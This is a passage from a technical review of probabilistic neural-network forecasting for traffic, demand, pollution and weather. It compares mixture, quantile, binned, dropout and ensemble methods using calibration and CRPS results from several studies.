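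A mixture density network can represent both regimes. It outputs $K$ normal distributions and a weight $\pi_k$ for each, and the loss is the negative log of their weighted sum:

$$L=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

A softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, produces the weights. In the example, the shortest 90% region has two pieces, from about 13 to 27 km/h and from 81 to 99 km/h. Together they are 32 km/h wide, less than a third as wide as the normal interval.

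*Unveiling Stochasticity* (Xiong, Fonod and Geroliminis, 2026) gave five traffic-forecasting networks a mixture layer with five components and left the rest of each network unchanged. It compared the mixture with a single normal distribution, using data from road sensors in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area and from a simulation of central Barcelona. The table shows the results for the most accurate of the five networks. Calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage, in percentage points, over ten levels from 50% to 95%. The CRPS and widths are in miles per hour for the American data and metres per second for Barcelona.

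| Dataset | Output | CRPS | Average width | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Normal | 2.37 | 8.16 | 5 |
| Los Angeles | Mixture | 2.23 | 6.40 | 1 |
| Bay Area | Normal | 1.17 | 4.29 | 4 |
| Bay Area | Mixture | 1.13 | 3.35 | 11 |
| Barcelona | Normal | 0.74 | 2.80 | 3 |
| Barcelona | Mixture | 0.69 | 2.30 | 1 |

The mixture had better CRPS and narrower intervals on all three datasets, and better calibration on two. For one Barcelona street, its forecast of speed half an hour ahead had separate peaks near 2 and 11 metres per second, while the point forecast fell between them.

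In the Bay Area, the mixture's intervals were too narrow. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because speeds there are closer to a normal distribution. That can only be part of the explanation, since a mixture can reproduce a single normal distribution exactly. Overfitting from the extra flexibility is a more likely cause. The mixture still had a better CRPS, a score that reacts only weakly to overconfidence.

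Mixtures can also be hard to train. If one component's mean lands exactly on an observation, shrinking its variance towards zero increases the likelihood without limit. Besher and colleagues list such collapsing components as a known source of instability, especially when data are sparse. They add that too few components limit the shapes the distribution can take, while too many require more computation and make training less stable. Xiong and colleagues started with wide components spread evenly over the range of the data, partly to keep training stable.

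### Rain, trips and other quantities with many zeros

If the network outputs a family of distributions that doesn't suit the data, its forecasts can be badly wrong even after perfect training. For example, a normal distribution for rainfall with a mean of 2 mm and a standard deviation of 4 mm gives a 31% chance of negative rain. Real rainfall has a large probability of being exactly zero and a long upper tail.

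Meteorologists have distributions suited to rainfall, such as an extreme-value distribution with all the probability below zero moved to zero. Garg and colleagues tried to train a network with one, but the gradients exploded, probably because some parameters are valid only within a limited range. They think constraining the parameters might have fixed the problem, but they instead forecast rain by assigning probabilities to bins of rainfall amounts.

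The choice of distribution family also matters for travel demand. Peng, Gao and Cats, in *Uncertainty-aware probabilistic travel demand forecasting for Mobility-on-Demand services*, predicted hourly taxi trips in 263 zones of New York. The average interval was 29 trips wide with a normal distribution and 13,761 trips wide with a log-normal distribution, which assumes that the logarithm of demand is normal. A log-normal distribution excludes zero, and its upper quantiles grow exponentially with its spread parameter. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 3, the 95th percentile is 139 times the median. Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent, including interval scores smaller than the interval widths they should include, so its finer rankings are weak evidence.

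Count distributions suit trips better. The negative binomial distribution covers whole numbers from zero upwards, and its variance can exceed its mean. Zhuang, Koutsopoulos and Wang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Sparse Travel Demand Prediction with Spatial-Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, add a probability $\pi$ of an extra zero. Their network outputs $\pi$, $n$ and $p$ for every pair of origin and destination zones, and the probability of $x$ trips is

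$$f(x)=\pi\,\mathbb 1\{x=0\}+(1-\pi)\binom{x+n-1}{n-1}(1-p)^x\,p^n$$

The training loss is again the negative log-likelihood. If $\pi=0.6$, $n=1$ and $p=0.5$, the chance of no trips is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, and the average is 0.4 trips.

They tested this zero-inflated distribution on ride data for 4,489 pairs of zones in Manhattan. The last three columns give the average width, in trips, of the interval between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

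| Time step | Share of zeros | Zero-inflated | Negative binomial | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 88% | 0.09 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| 15 minutes | 70% | 0.60 | 2.28 | 1.35 |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 3.28 | 5.75 | 2.28 |

Zhuang and colleagues regard the narrow intervals at 5 minutes as a strength, but they do not report coverage, and width alone does not show whether the intervals are right. The intervals may well be right, because if a pair of zones has no trips 95% of the time, both ends of the correct interval are zero. At 60 minutes, the plain negative binomial distribution gave more accurate point forecasts.

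In *SAUC*, Zhuang, Bu and colleagues (2024) criticize the field, pointing out that narrow intervals do not show that a model is calibrated. They also find that networks with negative binomial outputs still need correction after training. For traffic accidents and crime, they corrected forecasts near zero separately from larger ones. This made the calibration error for zeros about 20% lower than with the best alternatives.

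Zero-inflated distributions can also model the upper tail of demand poorly. *Uncertainty Quantification via Spatial-Temporal Tweedie Model* (2023) therefore replaces the two-part distribution with a Tweedie distribution, a single family that can give the value zero a positive probability and still have a long tail. In 2026, Besher and colleagues still listed counts with many zeros among the open challenges for spatiotemporal forecasting.

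### Quantiles and intervals

Quantile outputs avoid choosing a family. The network outputs the values that the outcome should fall below with probabilities of, say, 5%, 50% and 95%. The loss for a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ is the pinball loss:

$$\ell_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.95$, the loss is 0.95 per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.05 per unit when it is below. As with the mean interval score (MIS), these unequal penalties make the true quantile the forecast with the lowest expected loss.

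The MIS for a $(1-\rho)$ interval is $2/\rho$ times the sum of the pinball losses for its two ends. Wu and colleagues, who find the MIS easier to compute than the CRPS, also used it as a training loss. Training on it has the same target as training two quantiles, so any difference in results must come from the other terms in the loss or from the details of training.

Some losses instead reward narrow intervals and add a penalty when too few outcomes fall inside. Besher and colleagues note that these losses need extra tuning and are harder to optimise. They can also produce intervals with the right coverage overall but the wrong coverage in particular conditions. Suppose half of all hours are calm, with a standard deviation of 1, and half are volatile, with a standard deviation of 10. The narrowest set of intervals with 90% coverage overall covers 99% of outcomes in calm hours and only 81%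 in volatile ones. The MIS avoids this because its best interval has the right coverage in each situation.

### Quantiles that cross

Separately trained quantiles can be inconsistent. If the 90% quantile is 40 trips and the 95% quantile is 38, no probability distribution has both.

Rodrigues and Pereira (2018), in *Beyond expectation*, measured how often this happens. They forecast taxi pickups an hour ahead on a grid of 144 cells around Manhattan, and traffic speeds five minutes ahead on nine road segments in Copenhagen. The baseline used one ConvLSTM network for the mean and a separate one for each quantile. Their method, DeepJMQR, uses one ConvLSTM whose last layer outputs the mean and all the quantiles from the same internal features. Its loss is the squared error of the mean plus the pinball loss of every quantile.

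| Measure | Taxis: separate | Taxis: joint | Speeds: separate | Speeds: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of crossings | 292,022 | 408 | 81,810 | 0 |
| Total pinball loss | 2,852.1 | 2,857.3 | 55.25 | 55.33 |
| Coverage of 90% interval | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 93.1% |
| Average error of the mean forecast | 5.96 | 5.91 | 1.86 | 1.82 |

The two months of taxi test data contain about 420,000 single-cell forecasts, so the separate networks produced roughly seven crossings for every ten forecasts. Many were probably tiny and occurred in cells with hardly any taxis. Joint training removed nearly all the crossings and made the mean slightly more accurate. It raised the pinball loss by less than 0.2%, but the joint intervals for Copenhagen were somewhat too wide.

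Sharing features makes crossings rare, but 408 remain. A network can guarantee the right order by outputting the lowest quantile and then a series of positive steps up to the others. Sorting the quantiles after the forecast is simpler. If the forecasts for levels $\tau_1<\tau_2$ have crossed by an amount $d$, swapping them reduces the total pinball loss by $(\tau_2-\tau_1)\,d$, whatever the outcome.

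A network that outputs only a handful of quantiles also leaves the distribution between and beyond them undefined. Extreme quantiles are hard to learn because only one outcome in a hundred lies above the 99% quantile. Besher and colleagues describe a flood-forecasting method that fits an extreme-value distribution to the tail instead.

### Bins

A network can also use a softmax layer to output a probability for each of a set of bins that cover the range of outcomes. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability forecast for the bin containing the actual outcome. This approach can represent distributions that are skewed, have several peaks or give a high probability to an outcome of zero, without assuming a parametric family.

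Using bins limits the resolution of the forecast. Global temperatures span about 100 degrees, so 50 bins would each be 2 degrees wide. Garg and colleagues therefore predicted the change in temperature over three days, which has a much smaller range. Narrower bins also need more data, because fewer cases fall in each one. If a bin has a true frequency of 10%, an estimate from 1,000 independent cases has a sampling error of about 9% of that frequency. For a bin a tenth as wide, with a frequency of 1%, the error is about 31%. Garg and colleagues found that the predicted distributions were ragged early in training and became smooth only later. With 37 years of training data, their binned and normal outputs scored about equally well.

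Cross-entropy also ignores how far the misplaced probability is from the correct bin. Suppose two forecasts both give 20% to the correct temperature bin, but the first puts the remaining 80% in neighbouring bins and the second puts it in bins 30 degrees away. Their cross-entropy is the same, although the first forecast is far more useful. The CRPS would score the first one better. The outermost bins are also a problem, because a record temperature outside the range of the training data has no bin of its own.

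*Combining Distribution-Based Neural Networks to Predict Weather Forecast Probabilities* (Clare, Jamil and Morcrette, 2021) combines binned output distributions with Monte Carlo dropout. The forecasts were of geopotential at 500 hPa and temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up), three and five days ahead. Each variable had 100 equal-width bins, which were 1.02 degrees wide for temperature. Each of 32 dropout passes gave a full distribution at every grid point, and the forecast was the equal-weight average of these distributions, as in a deep ensemble. The averaged forecast had clearly smaller errors than a single pass.

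Clare and colleagues reduced each distribution to a single number by averaging over the bins, using the lower edge of each bin as its value. This makes every forecast about half a bin too low, or 0.5 degrees for temperature. Using midpoints would have avoided most of this error.

They also trained several networks on different sets of weather variables and combined them with a small second network, which output a new set of 100 probabilities. The second network took 30 minutes to train, compared with about 12 hours for each of the first ones. To save memory, they gave it only the average of each first-stage distribution, so a forecast with two separate peaks and a confident forecast halfway between them would give it the same input.

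### Why separate distributions cannot give joint probabilities

The outputs described so far give only the marginal distribution at each place and time. Suppose two sites upstream of a town each have a 20% chance of 50 mm of rain and an 80% chance of none. Even if the forecast for each site is exactly right, the distribution of their total rainfall also depends on how rainfall at the two sites is related.

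| Total over both sites | Independent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 64% | 80% |
| 50 mm | 32% | 0% |
| 100 mm | 4% | 20% |

If the river floods when the total exceeds 80 mm, the chance of a flood is 4% in one case and 20% in the other. It would be zero if rain at one site always meant a dry day at the other. The average total is 20 mm in every case. Because the losses in this section score each site separately, more data or a better-fitting family of distributions would not help distinguish these cases.

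The dependence between sites also changes from day to day. Garg and colleagues note that rain can come from local showers or from widespread cloud layers. Two sites 30 km apart may be nearly independent on a day of showers and almost fully dependent when a front passes, even if the chance of rain at each site is 20% on both days.

One remedy is to output a covariance matrix, but a full one is huge. For 207 road sensors and 12 time steps, it has about 3.1 million distinct entries. A low-rank version writes the matrix as

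$$\Sigma=D+LL^\top$$

where $D$ is diagonal and $L$ has only a few columns. Each column describes a shared pattern of error, such as congestion building up faster than expected across the city. With ten columns, the network outputs about 27,000 numbers instead. Besher and colleagues report that Zheng and Sun (2024) improved calibration by modelling the correlation of errors across time steps in this way. He and colleagues (2026) used low-rank covariances inside a mixture, which also allows several regimes.

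Another remedy connects the separate distributions with a copula. For a normal copula, the software draws correlated normal numbers, one per location, converts each into a probability with $\Phi$, and takes the matching quantile of that location's forecast. This leaves the marginal distributions unchanged, so it works whether the network outputs mixtures, quantiles or bins.

The normal copula models extremes poorly because its link between locations weakens as events become rarer. With a correlation of 0.5, if one site exceeds its 95th percentile, the other does so 24% of the time, but at the 99.9th percentile this falls to 5%. A flood forecast based on this copula could badly understate the chance of extreme rain at both sites at once.

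A third approach is to train a network that takes random numbers as input and outputs a whole map, as FGN does. Each run gives one possible future for all locations together. The chance of a flood is the share of runs in which the total rainfall exceeds the threshold.

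## The methods compared on the same forecasting tasks

Coverage figures from separate papers are hard to compare because some quantities are much easier to forecast than others. Five comparisons reduce this problem by testing several methods on the same data, usually with similar base networks. Four are from 2021 and 2022 and use networks that are now old, while the fifth appeared in September 2026. MC dropout ranks at or near the bottom for calibration in most of them. However, most of these tests left the noise in the outcomes out of MC dropout's intervals, which may partly explain the poor result.

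### Intervals that leave out the noise

Wu and colleagues tested six methods on three problems. They forecast fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in Beijing with a two-layer ConvLSTM, and traffic speeds in Los Angeles and COVID-19 deaths in US states with the graph network DCRNN. The methods were:

- MC dropout, with a dropout rate of 5% and 50 passes
- a bootstrap of 25 networks, each trained on a random half of the data
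- SG-MCMC, which adds random noise to the training steps so that the weights wander among good solutions, and which supplied 25 approximate samples from the posterior
- quantile regression for the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles
- spline quantile regression, in which the network outputs a quantile curve made of five straight pieces and trains on the CRPS
- MIS regression, which trains on the mean interval score (MIS) plus the absolute error of a point forecast

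The table shows the results for the first 12 hours of the pollution forecasts, in micrograms per cubic metre. The average miss is how far outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals on average, counting those inside as zero. It equals the MIS minus the width, divided by 40. The last column roughly estimates coverage, assuming normal errors and constant widths.

| Method | Average error | Width | MIS | Average miss | Estimated coverage |
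|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 22.1 | 8.5 | 736.5 | 18.2 | 12% |
| Bootstrap | 22.3 | 28.8 | 469.4 | 11.0 | 39% |
| SG-MCMC | 21.8 | 57.4 | 223.6 | 4.2 | 71% |
| Spline quantiles | 23.4 | 82.5 | 188.3 | 2.6 | 84% |
| Quantile regression | 24.9 | 115.3 | 157.5 | 1.1 | 94% |
| MIS regression | 24.4 | 137.3 | 147.7 | 0.3 | 98% |

The dropout network made more accurate point forecasts than MIS regression, but its intervals extended only about 4 units either side of the forecast, although the typical error was 22 units.

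Wu and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods give better point forecasts and frequentist methods give better intervals. The table suggests that the quality of the intervals depends instead on what they measure. The intervals from the bootstrap, dropout and apparently SG-MCMC show the range of predictions from different networks, while the other three methods predict the range of the outcomes, which includes the noise. This would explain why the bootstrap has the second-worst score even though it is a frequentist method. The bootstrap and SG-MCMC also had only 25 samples each, which limits a nominal 95% interval to about 88% coverage even if the samples are perfect.

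Adding a simple noise term might have removed dropout's disadvantage on the pollution data. If dropout's errors were normal with a mean absolute error of 22.1, their standard deviation would be 27.7. A constant interval 109 units wide would then have an MIS of about 130, better than MIS regression's 147.7. Real pollution errors have heavier tails, so 130 is optimistic, but the dropout network's accuracy clearly did not cause its disadvantage.

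MIS regression was also trained on the score that Wu and colleagues used to evaluate it, but this advantage seems to have mattered less. Quantile regression, which has the same target, scored within 7% of it on these pollution forecasts and did better at forecasting deaths one and two weeks ahead.

The gap is smaller for traffic. This table gives the widths and scores of the 95% intervals in miles per hour.

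| Method | 15 minutes: width | 15 minutes: MIS | 1 hour: width | 1 hour: MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 9.0 | 27.6 | 14.5 | 43.1 |
| Bootstrap | 5.8 | 39.8 | 11.7 | 38.6 |
| SG-MCMC | 8.7 | 32.2 | 18.8 | 30.4 |
| Spline quantiles | 8.4 | 29.0 | 8.4 | 60.6 |
| Quantile regression | 12.4 | 18.3 | 14.5 | 25.7 |
| MIS regression | 12.5 | 18.3 | 15.6 | 24.3 |

At 15 minutes, dropout came third of six. Its intervals were 3.6 times as wide as its average error, compared with 0.4 times for pollution, although the dropout rate was 5% in both cases. The dropout rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how wide the intervals will be.

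At one hour, dropout's intervals were on average as wide as those of quantile regression, but their score was much worse. Outcomes fell outside them by an average of 0.72 miles per hour, compared with 0.28 for quantile regression. Dropout's point forecasts were also less accurate, with an average error of 3.70 against 3.19, which accounts for some of the difference. Its intervals were probably also wide at the wrong times and places. A noise term that the network predicts for each sensor and time might fix that, but a constant one would not.

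The spline results show that a direct distributional output can be overconfident too. Its intervals stayed 8.4 miles per hour wide at every lead time, while its average error grew from 2.67 to 3.75. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pieces in the curve. The training loss may also have contributed, because the CRPS only weakly penalizes a spread that is too small.

The COVID-19 data cover the 50 states for 16 weeks, from May to September 2020. A network trained on the death counts alone did badly, so Wu and colleagues trained the networks to correct the forecasts of GLEAM, a simulation of how the epidemic spreads. One week ahead, dropout had an MIS of 790, which was better than the bootstrap (857) and the spline (1,050) but worse than quantile regression (413) and MIS regression (428). These rankings are weak evidence because they come from so few weeks of a single epidemic.

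Wu and colleagues estimate that the bootstrap and SG-MCMC need 25 times as much computation as dropout, quantile regression or MIS regression. However, the two regression methods need retraining for each new interval level, whereas one set of dropout samples gives intervals at any level.

### Equal accuracy, unequal spread

The effect of spread is easier to isolate in the weather comparison by Garg and colleagues, because the methods were almost equally accurate. Garg and colleagues used one deep convolutional network and changed only its output and training loss. The data were global reanalysis on a coarse 32 by 64 grid, with 1979–2015 for training and 2017–2018 for testing. Each network forecast the weather three days ahead in a single step. MC dropout used 50 forward passes at a dropout rate of 10%, the normal output was trained on the CRPS, and the binned output had 50 bins.

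The table gives the spread–skill ratio and CRPS for geopotential at 500 hPa, temperature at 850 hPa and six-hour total rainfall. CRPS is in m²/s² for geopotential, degrees for temperature and millimetres for rainfall.

| Method | Geopotential: ratio | Geopotential: CRPS | Temperature: ratio | Temperature: CRPS | Rainfall: ratio | Rainfall: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | – | 194.9 | – | 1.24 | – | 0.65 |
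| MC dropout | 0.40 | 155.7 | 0.34 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Normal output | 0.87 | 142.7 | 0.92 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Binned output | 0.91 | 142.6 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| ECMWF physical ensemble | 1.05 | 65.6 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

For geopotential, the root mean squared error of the mean forecast was 313 with dropout, 315 with the normal output and 327 with bins. But dropout's CRPS was 9% worse than that of the other two methods, so the difference must come from the spread. Dropout's spread–skill ratio was 0.40, so the variance between passes was only 16% of the squared error, and a noise term would have had to supply the other 84% for the spread to match the error.

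Calibration can lower a forecast's CRPS only to a limit set by the forecast's accuracy. The CRPS of a perfectly calibrated normal forecast is about 71% of its average absolute error. The point network's average error for geopotential was 194.9, so a perfectly calibrated normal forecast with the same error would have a CRPS of about 138. The normal output scored 142.7, close to this limit. ECMWF's physical ensemble scored 65.6 because its forecasts were much more accurate. This comparison predates learned ensembles such as AIFS-ENS.

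This comparison is fairer than most but not perfectly controlled. Garg and colleagues trained a separate binned network for each variable, while the dropout and normal-output networks predicted geopotential and temperature together. The scores are also computed separately at each grid point, so they don't measure the spatial coherence of the weather map from each dropout pass, which Garg and colleagues point out as an advantage.

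### Raising the dropout rate instead

One way to address a small spread is to switch off more units. Garg and colleagues tried dropout rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Going above 10% improved the spread–skill ratio slightly, but made both the mean forecast and the CRPS much worse.

A much higher dropout rate did less damage in a test on rivers. In *Uncertainty estimation with deep learning for rainfall–runoff modeling*, Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) predicted daily flow in 531 US river basins with an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its memory. They trained it on data from 1980–1990 and tested it on data from 1995–2005. The network received no earlier flow measurements. It did receive the actual weather, so the intervals did not have to allow for errors in a rainfall forecast.

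The comparison covered MC dropout and three mixture outputs. The first mixture combined ten normal distributions. The second combined three asymmetric Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal and can have a longer tail on one side, as errors in river flow often do. The third averaged over many asymmetric Laplace distributions instead of a fixed number. The mixture networks were trained on their likelihood, while the dropout network was trained on squared error and had no noise term.

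Klotz and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its best calibration. For dropout, they tested rates from 10% to 75% and chose 75%. Because this was the highest rate tested, a higher one might have been better calibrated. They measured accuracy with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average flow. In the median basin, the dropout network reached 0.76, the same as an ordinary LSTM. Its average over all basins was 0.65, lower than the ordinary LSTM's 0.68, so it must have done badly in some of them.

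It is unclear why the river network tolerated so much dropout when the weather network did not. One possible reason is its size, since the search also selected 500 memory cells for the dropout model, twice as many as for each mixture model.

Even with these settings, dropout had the worst calibration of the four methods, and the mixture of three Laplace distributions had the best. Dropout's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was on average a third narrower than the mixture's. Observed flows exceeded dropout's highest quantiles too often, which is a serious fault in flood forecasting.

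In the middle of the distribution, too many observed flows fell below the quantiles predicted with dropout. Klotz and colleagues interpret this as underconfidence, but forecasts that are too high would produce the same pattern. The dropout network did overestimate the average flow in the typical basin, so bias seems at least as likely an explanation.

Klotz and colleagues call the comparison "only partially fair" because the mixtures estimate aleatoric uncertainty, while dropout estimates a form of epistemic uncertainty. They also mention a contrary result from Althoff and colleagues (2021), who found that dropout gave wider and more reliable uncertainty bands than an ensemble in a single river basin.

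The river test also shows that dropout can be slow to use, even though it takes little compute to train. Klotz and colleagues drew 7,500 samples for each basin and day. They estimate that drawing these with dropout would take 36 days at their standard batch size, because every sample requires another run of the network. The Laplace mixture took about 14 hours, because the network runs once and the software then samples from its output.

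*Evaluating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties of time series deep learning models* (2019), a study of soil moisture, both tuned the dropout rate and added a learned noise variance to the dropout variance. It used one year of data for training, a second to find a dropout rate at which the predicted uncertainty matched the size of the errors, and a third for testing. According to Klotz and colleagues, dropout alone tended to understate the uncertainty in that study, and combining the two variances represented it better.

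### When the noise term is included

Missing noise is not always the whole explanation, because dropout can have the wrong coverage even with a noise term. Murad, Kraemer and colleagues (2021) show this in *Probabilistic Deep Learning to Quantify Uncertainty in Air Quality Forecasting*. They forecast fine and coarse particles in the air at four monitoring stations in Trondheim, Norway, over the next 24 hours, training on data from 2019 and testing on January 2020. Every network output a mean and a variance, so the intervals included both noise and disagreement between samples.

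The dropout models used a rate of 50% and 1,000 passes, and the deep ensemble had ten networks. Murad and colleagues also tested a Bayesian neural network, which learns a separate distribution for every weight. The table shows averages over the eight series, one for each particle size at each station. The intervals have a nominal coverage of 95%, and widths and errors are in micrograms per cubic metre.

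| Method | Coverage | Average width | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | 93% | 19.8 | 5.3 |
| Graph network with dropout | 79% | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| LSTM with dropout | 72% | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 70% | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Standard network with dropout | 67% | 9.9 | 5.7 |

Dropout and the deep ensemble were both overconfident. The ensemble's intervals imply an average standard deviation of about 2.7, half its typical error. The ensemble had a noise term, so that term must have been too small.

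Overfitting is a likely cause. A flexible network trained on a single year of data can fit that year so closely that its training errors are much smaller than its later errors. The predicted variance is learned from the training errors, so it would then be too small. The Bayesian network's training loss penalises weight distributions that move far from the prior, which may have limited this problem. Murad and colleagues did not test this explanation.

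The test month may also have been unusually difficult, since pollution in one winter month could easily differ from the average of the training year. Murad and colleagues found a similar failure with quantile regression using decision trees, which involves neither dropout nor a neural network. At one station, the intervals between its 5% and 95% quantiles contained only 61% of the outcomes for fine particles and 72% for coarse ones.

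The difference in coverage between dropout (67%) and the deep ensemble (70%) is too small to favour either. One month has only 744 hours, and pollution in one hour is closely related to pollution in the next. Changing the base network had a larger effect. At the same dropout rate, replacing the standard network with a graph network, which learns the links between stations, raised coverage from 67% to 79%.

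Other work has reached the intended coverage by combining dropout with a second source of uncertainty. *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (2017) adds a term for errors in the model's form and reports 95% coverage. In the traffic tests by Qian and colleagues, adding a variance output was enough to bring dropout's coverage close to 95%. Those networks had at least 170 sensors, compared with four stations in Trondheim. The difference would fit the overfitting explanation, because more series give a variance output more errors to learn from.

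### Opposite results on two datasets in 2026

Besher and colleagues included a new comparison in their September 2026 survey. Their spatiotemporal test used daily COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces from September 2020 to October 2022. Each model received 60 days of data and forecast the last 30 days. They also forecast 24 hours of road occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is over a sensor, at 963 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. They classify this task as multivariate because the models received no sensor locations.

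The Belgian test compared 16 models and the Bay Area test compared 13. The table shows six that were in both. The fixed-width model puts an interval of the same width around every LSTM forecast. DeepAR is a recurrent network that outputs the parameters of a distribution. TimeGrad is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast through many small steps. Chronos-2 is a foundation model, trained in advance on a large collection of time series and used here without further training. The scores are in cases for Belgium and percentage points of occupancy for the Bay Area.

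| Method | Belgium: coverage | Belgium: CRPS | Belgium: MIS | Bay Area: coverage | Bay Area: CRPS | Bay Area: MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with dropout | 27% | 133.7 | 3,718 | 91% | 0.85 | 15.3 |
| LSTM, fixed width | 99% | 71.9 | 677 | 97% | 0.99 | 15.8 |
| LSTM, quantiles | 97% | 84.7 | 665 | 93% | 0.77 | 9.7 |
| DeepAR | 82% | 48.3 | 489 | 97% | 1.57 | 19.6 |
| TimeGrad | 56% | 54.6 | 762 | 95% | 0.90 | 11.7 |
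| Chronos-2 | 98% | 44.3 | 447 | 99% | 1.09 | 23.2 |

Dropout had the third-best CRPS of the 13 models in the Bay Area and the second-worst of the 16 in Belgium. DeepAR and Chronos-2 did well in Belgium and poorly in the Bay Area. GCEN, a graph network that takes random noise as input, had the best average CRPS in Belgium, 42.2, although its 95% intervals covered only 86% of outcomes.

Inaccurate point forecasts were a large part of dropout's problem in Belgium. Its average error was 153 cases, the highest of all 16 models, compared with 97 for the fixed-width LSTM. Even a perfectly calibrated normal distribution around forecasts with dropout's average error would have a CRPS of about 108. Correcting the spread alone would therefore close less than a third of the gap between dropout and DeepAR.

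The dropout model may also have had too little training. It came from a different software implementation and trained in under 4 seconds, while the other LSTM models in the Belgian test took 25 to 49 seconds. Besher and colleagues describe it as an LSTM with dropout active at forecast time and do not mention a noise term.

They used default settings, one training run and one forecast period for each dataset, and they present the results as illustrative. The Belgian coverage figures are based on 330 outcomes, all from the same 30 days of one epidemic. If a model predicted the wrong direction for cases that month, it could miss in most provinces at once. A coverage of 27% may therefore reflect one bad forecast more than a general property of the method.

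### How much the missing noise explains

How much of dropout's low coverage comes from omitting the noise term varies by dataset. The omission explains nearly all of it in Qian and colleagues' traffic counts. Calculations for Beijing pollution and three-day weather suggest the same, although nobody ran those tests with the noise term added. In Trondheim, coverage was low even with noise included. In Belgium, inaccurate forecasts mattered more than the missing noise term.

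Qian and colleagues also tested an ensemble without noise terms. They used fast geometric ensembling, which saves several networks at different points in a single training run. The 95% intervals from ten of these networks covered 31%, 43% and 38% of outcomes on three of the traffic datasets, slightly less on average than the intervals from plain dropout.

Several of the rankings compare different quantities because the dropout intervals leave out the noise in the outcome. Wu, Garg and Klotz and their colleagues all compared dropout intervals for the model's prediction with direct outputs that describe the outcome itself. Their results are good evidence against using plain dropout as a complete forecast, but much weaker evidence about dropout combined with a good noise term. Later weather models that use dropout while training on a scoring rule have achieved good scores.

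Of these five comparisons, only the one by Murad and colleagues includes a standard deep ensemble, and its test lasted a month. Besher and colleagues include a "bootstrap ensemble", but its average error is identical to that of the fixed-width LSTM on every dataset, which suggests that it resamples the errors of one network instead of combining several networks.

None of the five comparisons measured coverage for joint quantities such as the total rain over a catchment, where dropout and ensembles may have an advantage. None was designed to test how the methods perform when conditions change.

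## Random networks trained on a scoring rule

In most of these comparisons, the dropout network was trained only for accuracy, so any spread among its forecasts was a by-product. Several recent weather models learn the spread itself. Each training step runs a randomised network two or more times on the same past weather, computes the CRPS of the resulting forecasts against what happened next, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The randomness can come from dropout or from random numbers fed to the network as an extra input.

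### Learning spread from two members

The usual loss is the fair CRPS, which leaves out the pairs that match a member with itself, or a close relative of it. For members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and outcome $y$, it is

$$\text{fCRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j\ne k}|x_j-x_k|$$

With two members this becomes

$$\text{fCRPS}=\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\big)$$

Suppose the members predict 10 and 14 degrees. If the outcome is 13, their average distance from it is 2 and half the distance between them is also 2, so the score is 0. If the outcome is 17, the score is 5 − 2 = 3. The score is zero whenever the outcome lies between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one.

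This does not reward a network for spreading its members without limit, because the members come from independent random draws and the network cannot deliberately place one on each side of the outcome. Suppose it outputs −100 half of the time and 100 the other half. Both members then land on the same side of any realistic temperature in half of the cases. For an outcome of 13, the score is 87 or 113 in those cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 50.

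Averaged over many draws, the fair CRPS equals the CRPS of the distribution the members are drawn from, so the true distribution gives the best (lowest) expected score. Suppose outcomes and members are both normally distributed around the forecast mean, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Members with no spread score 1.60 on average, compared with 1.22 for a standard deviation of 1 degree, 1.13 for the correct 2 degrees, and 1.31 for 4 degrees.

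The fair CRPS has a weakness that Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, set out to fix. If all members but one equal the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. For example, with an outcome of 13, members of 13 and 14 score 0, and so do members of 13 and 1,000. Exact matches should be rare, but networks commonly train with low-precision numbers, and the rounding makes such cases more likely. The remedy is the almost fair CRPS, which mixes in a little of the ordinary score:

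$$\text{afCRPS}=\alpha\,\text{fCRPS}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{CRPS}$$

With $\alpha=0.95$, the value Lang and colleagues use, a two-member ensemble of 10 and 14 scores 0.05 for an outcome of 13, while an ensemble of 13 and 1,000 scores 12.3.

The ordinary CRPS alone would be a poor training loss for small ensembles, because it pairs each member with itself, which reduces the reward for spread. The table shows the spread that minimises each loss, as a percentage of the correct spread, when outcomes and ensemble members are normally distributed with the same mean.

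| Training loss | 2 members | 4 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS | 38% | 63% | 83% |
| Almost fair CRPS, α = 0.95 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Fair CRPS | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two ensemble members are enough for training with the fair or almost fair version of the scoring rule. Using so few limits the computation per training step, which grows with the number of members.

### AIFS-CRPS and its operational version

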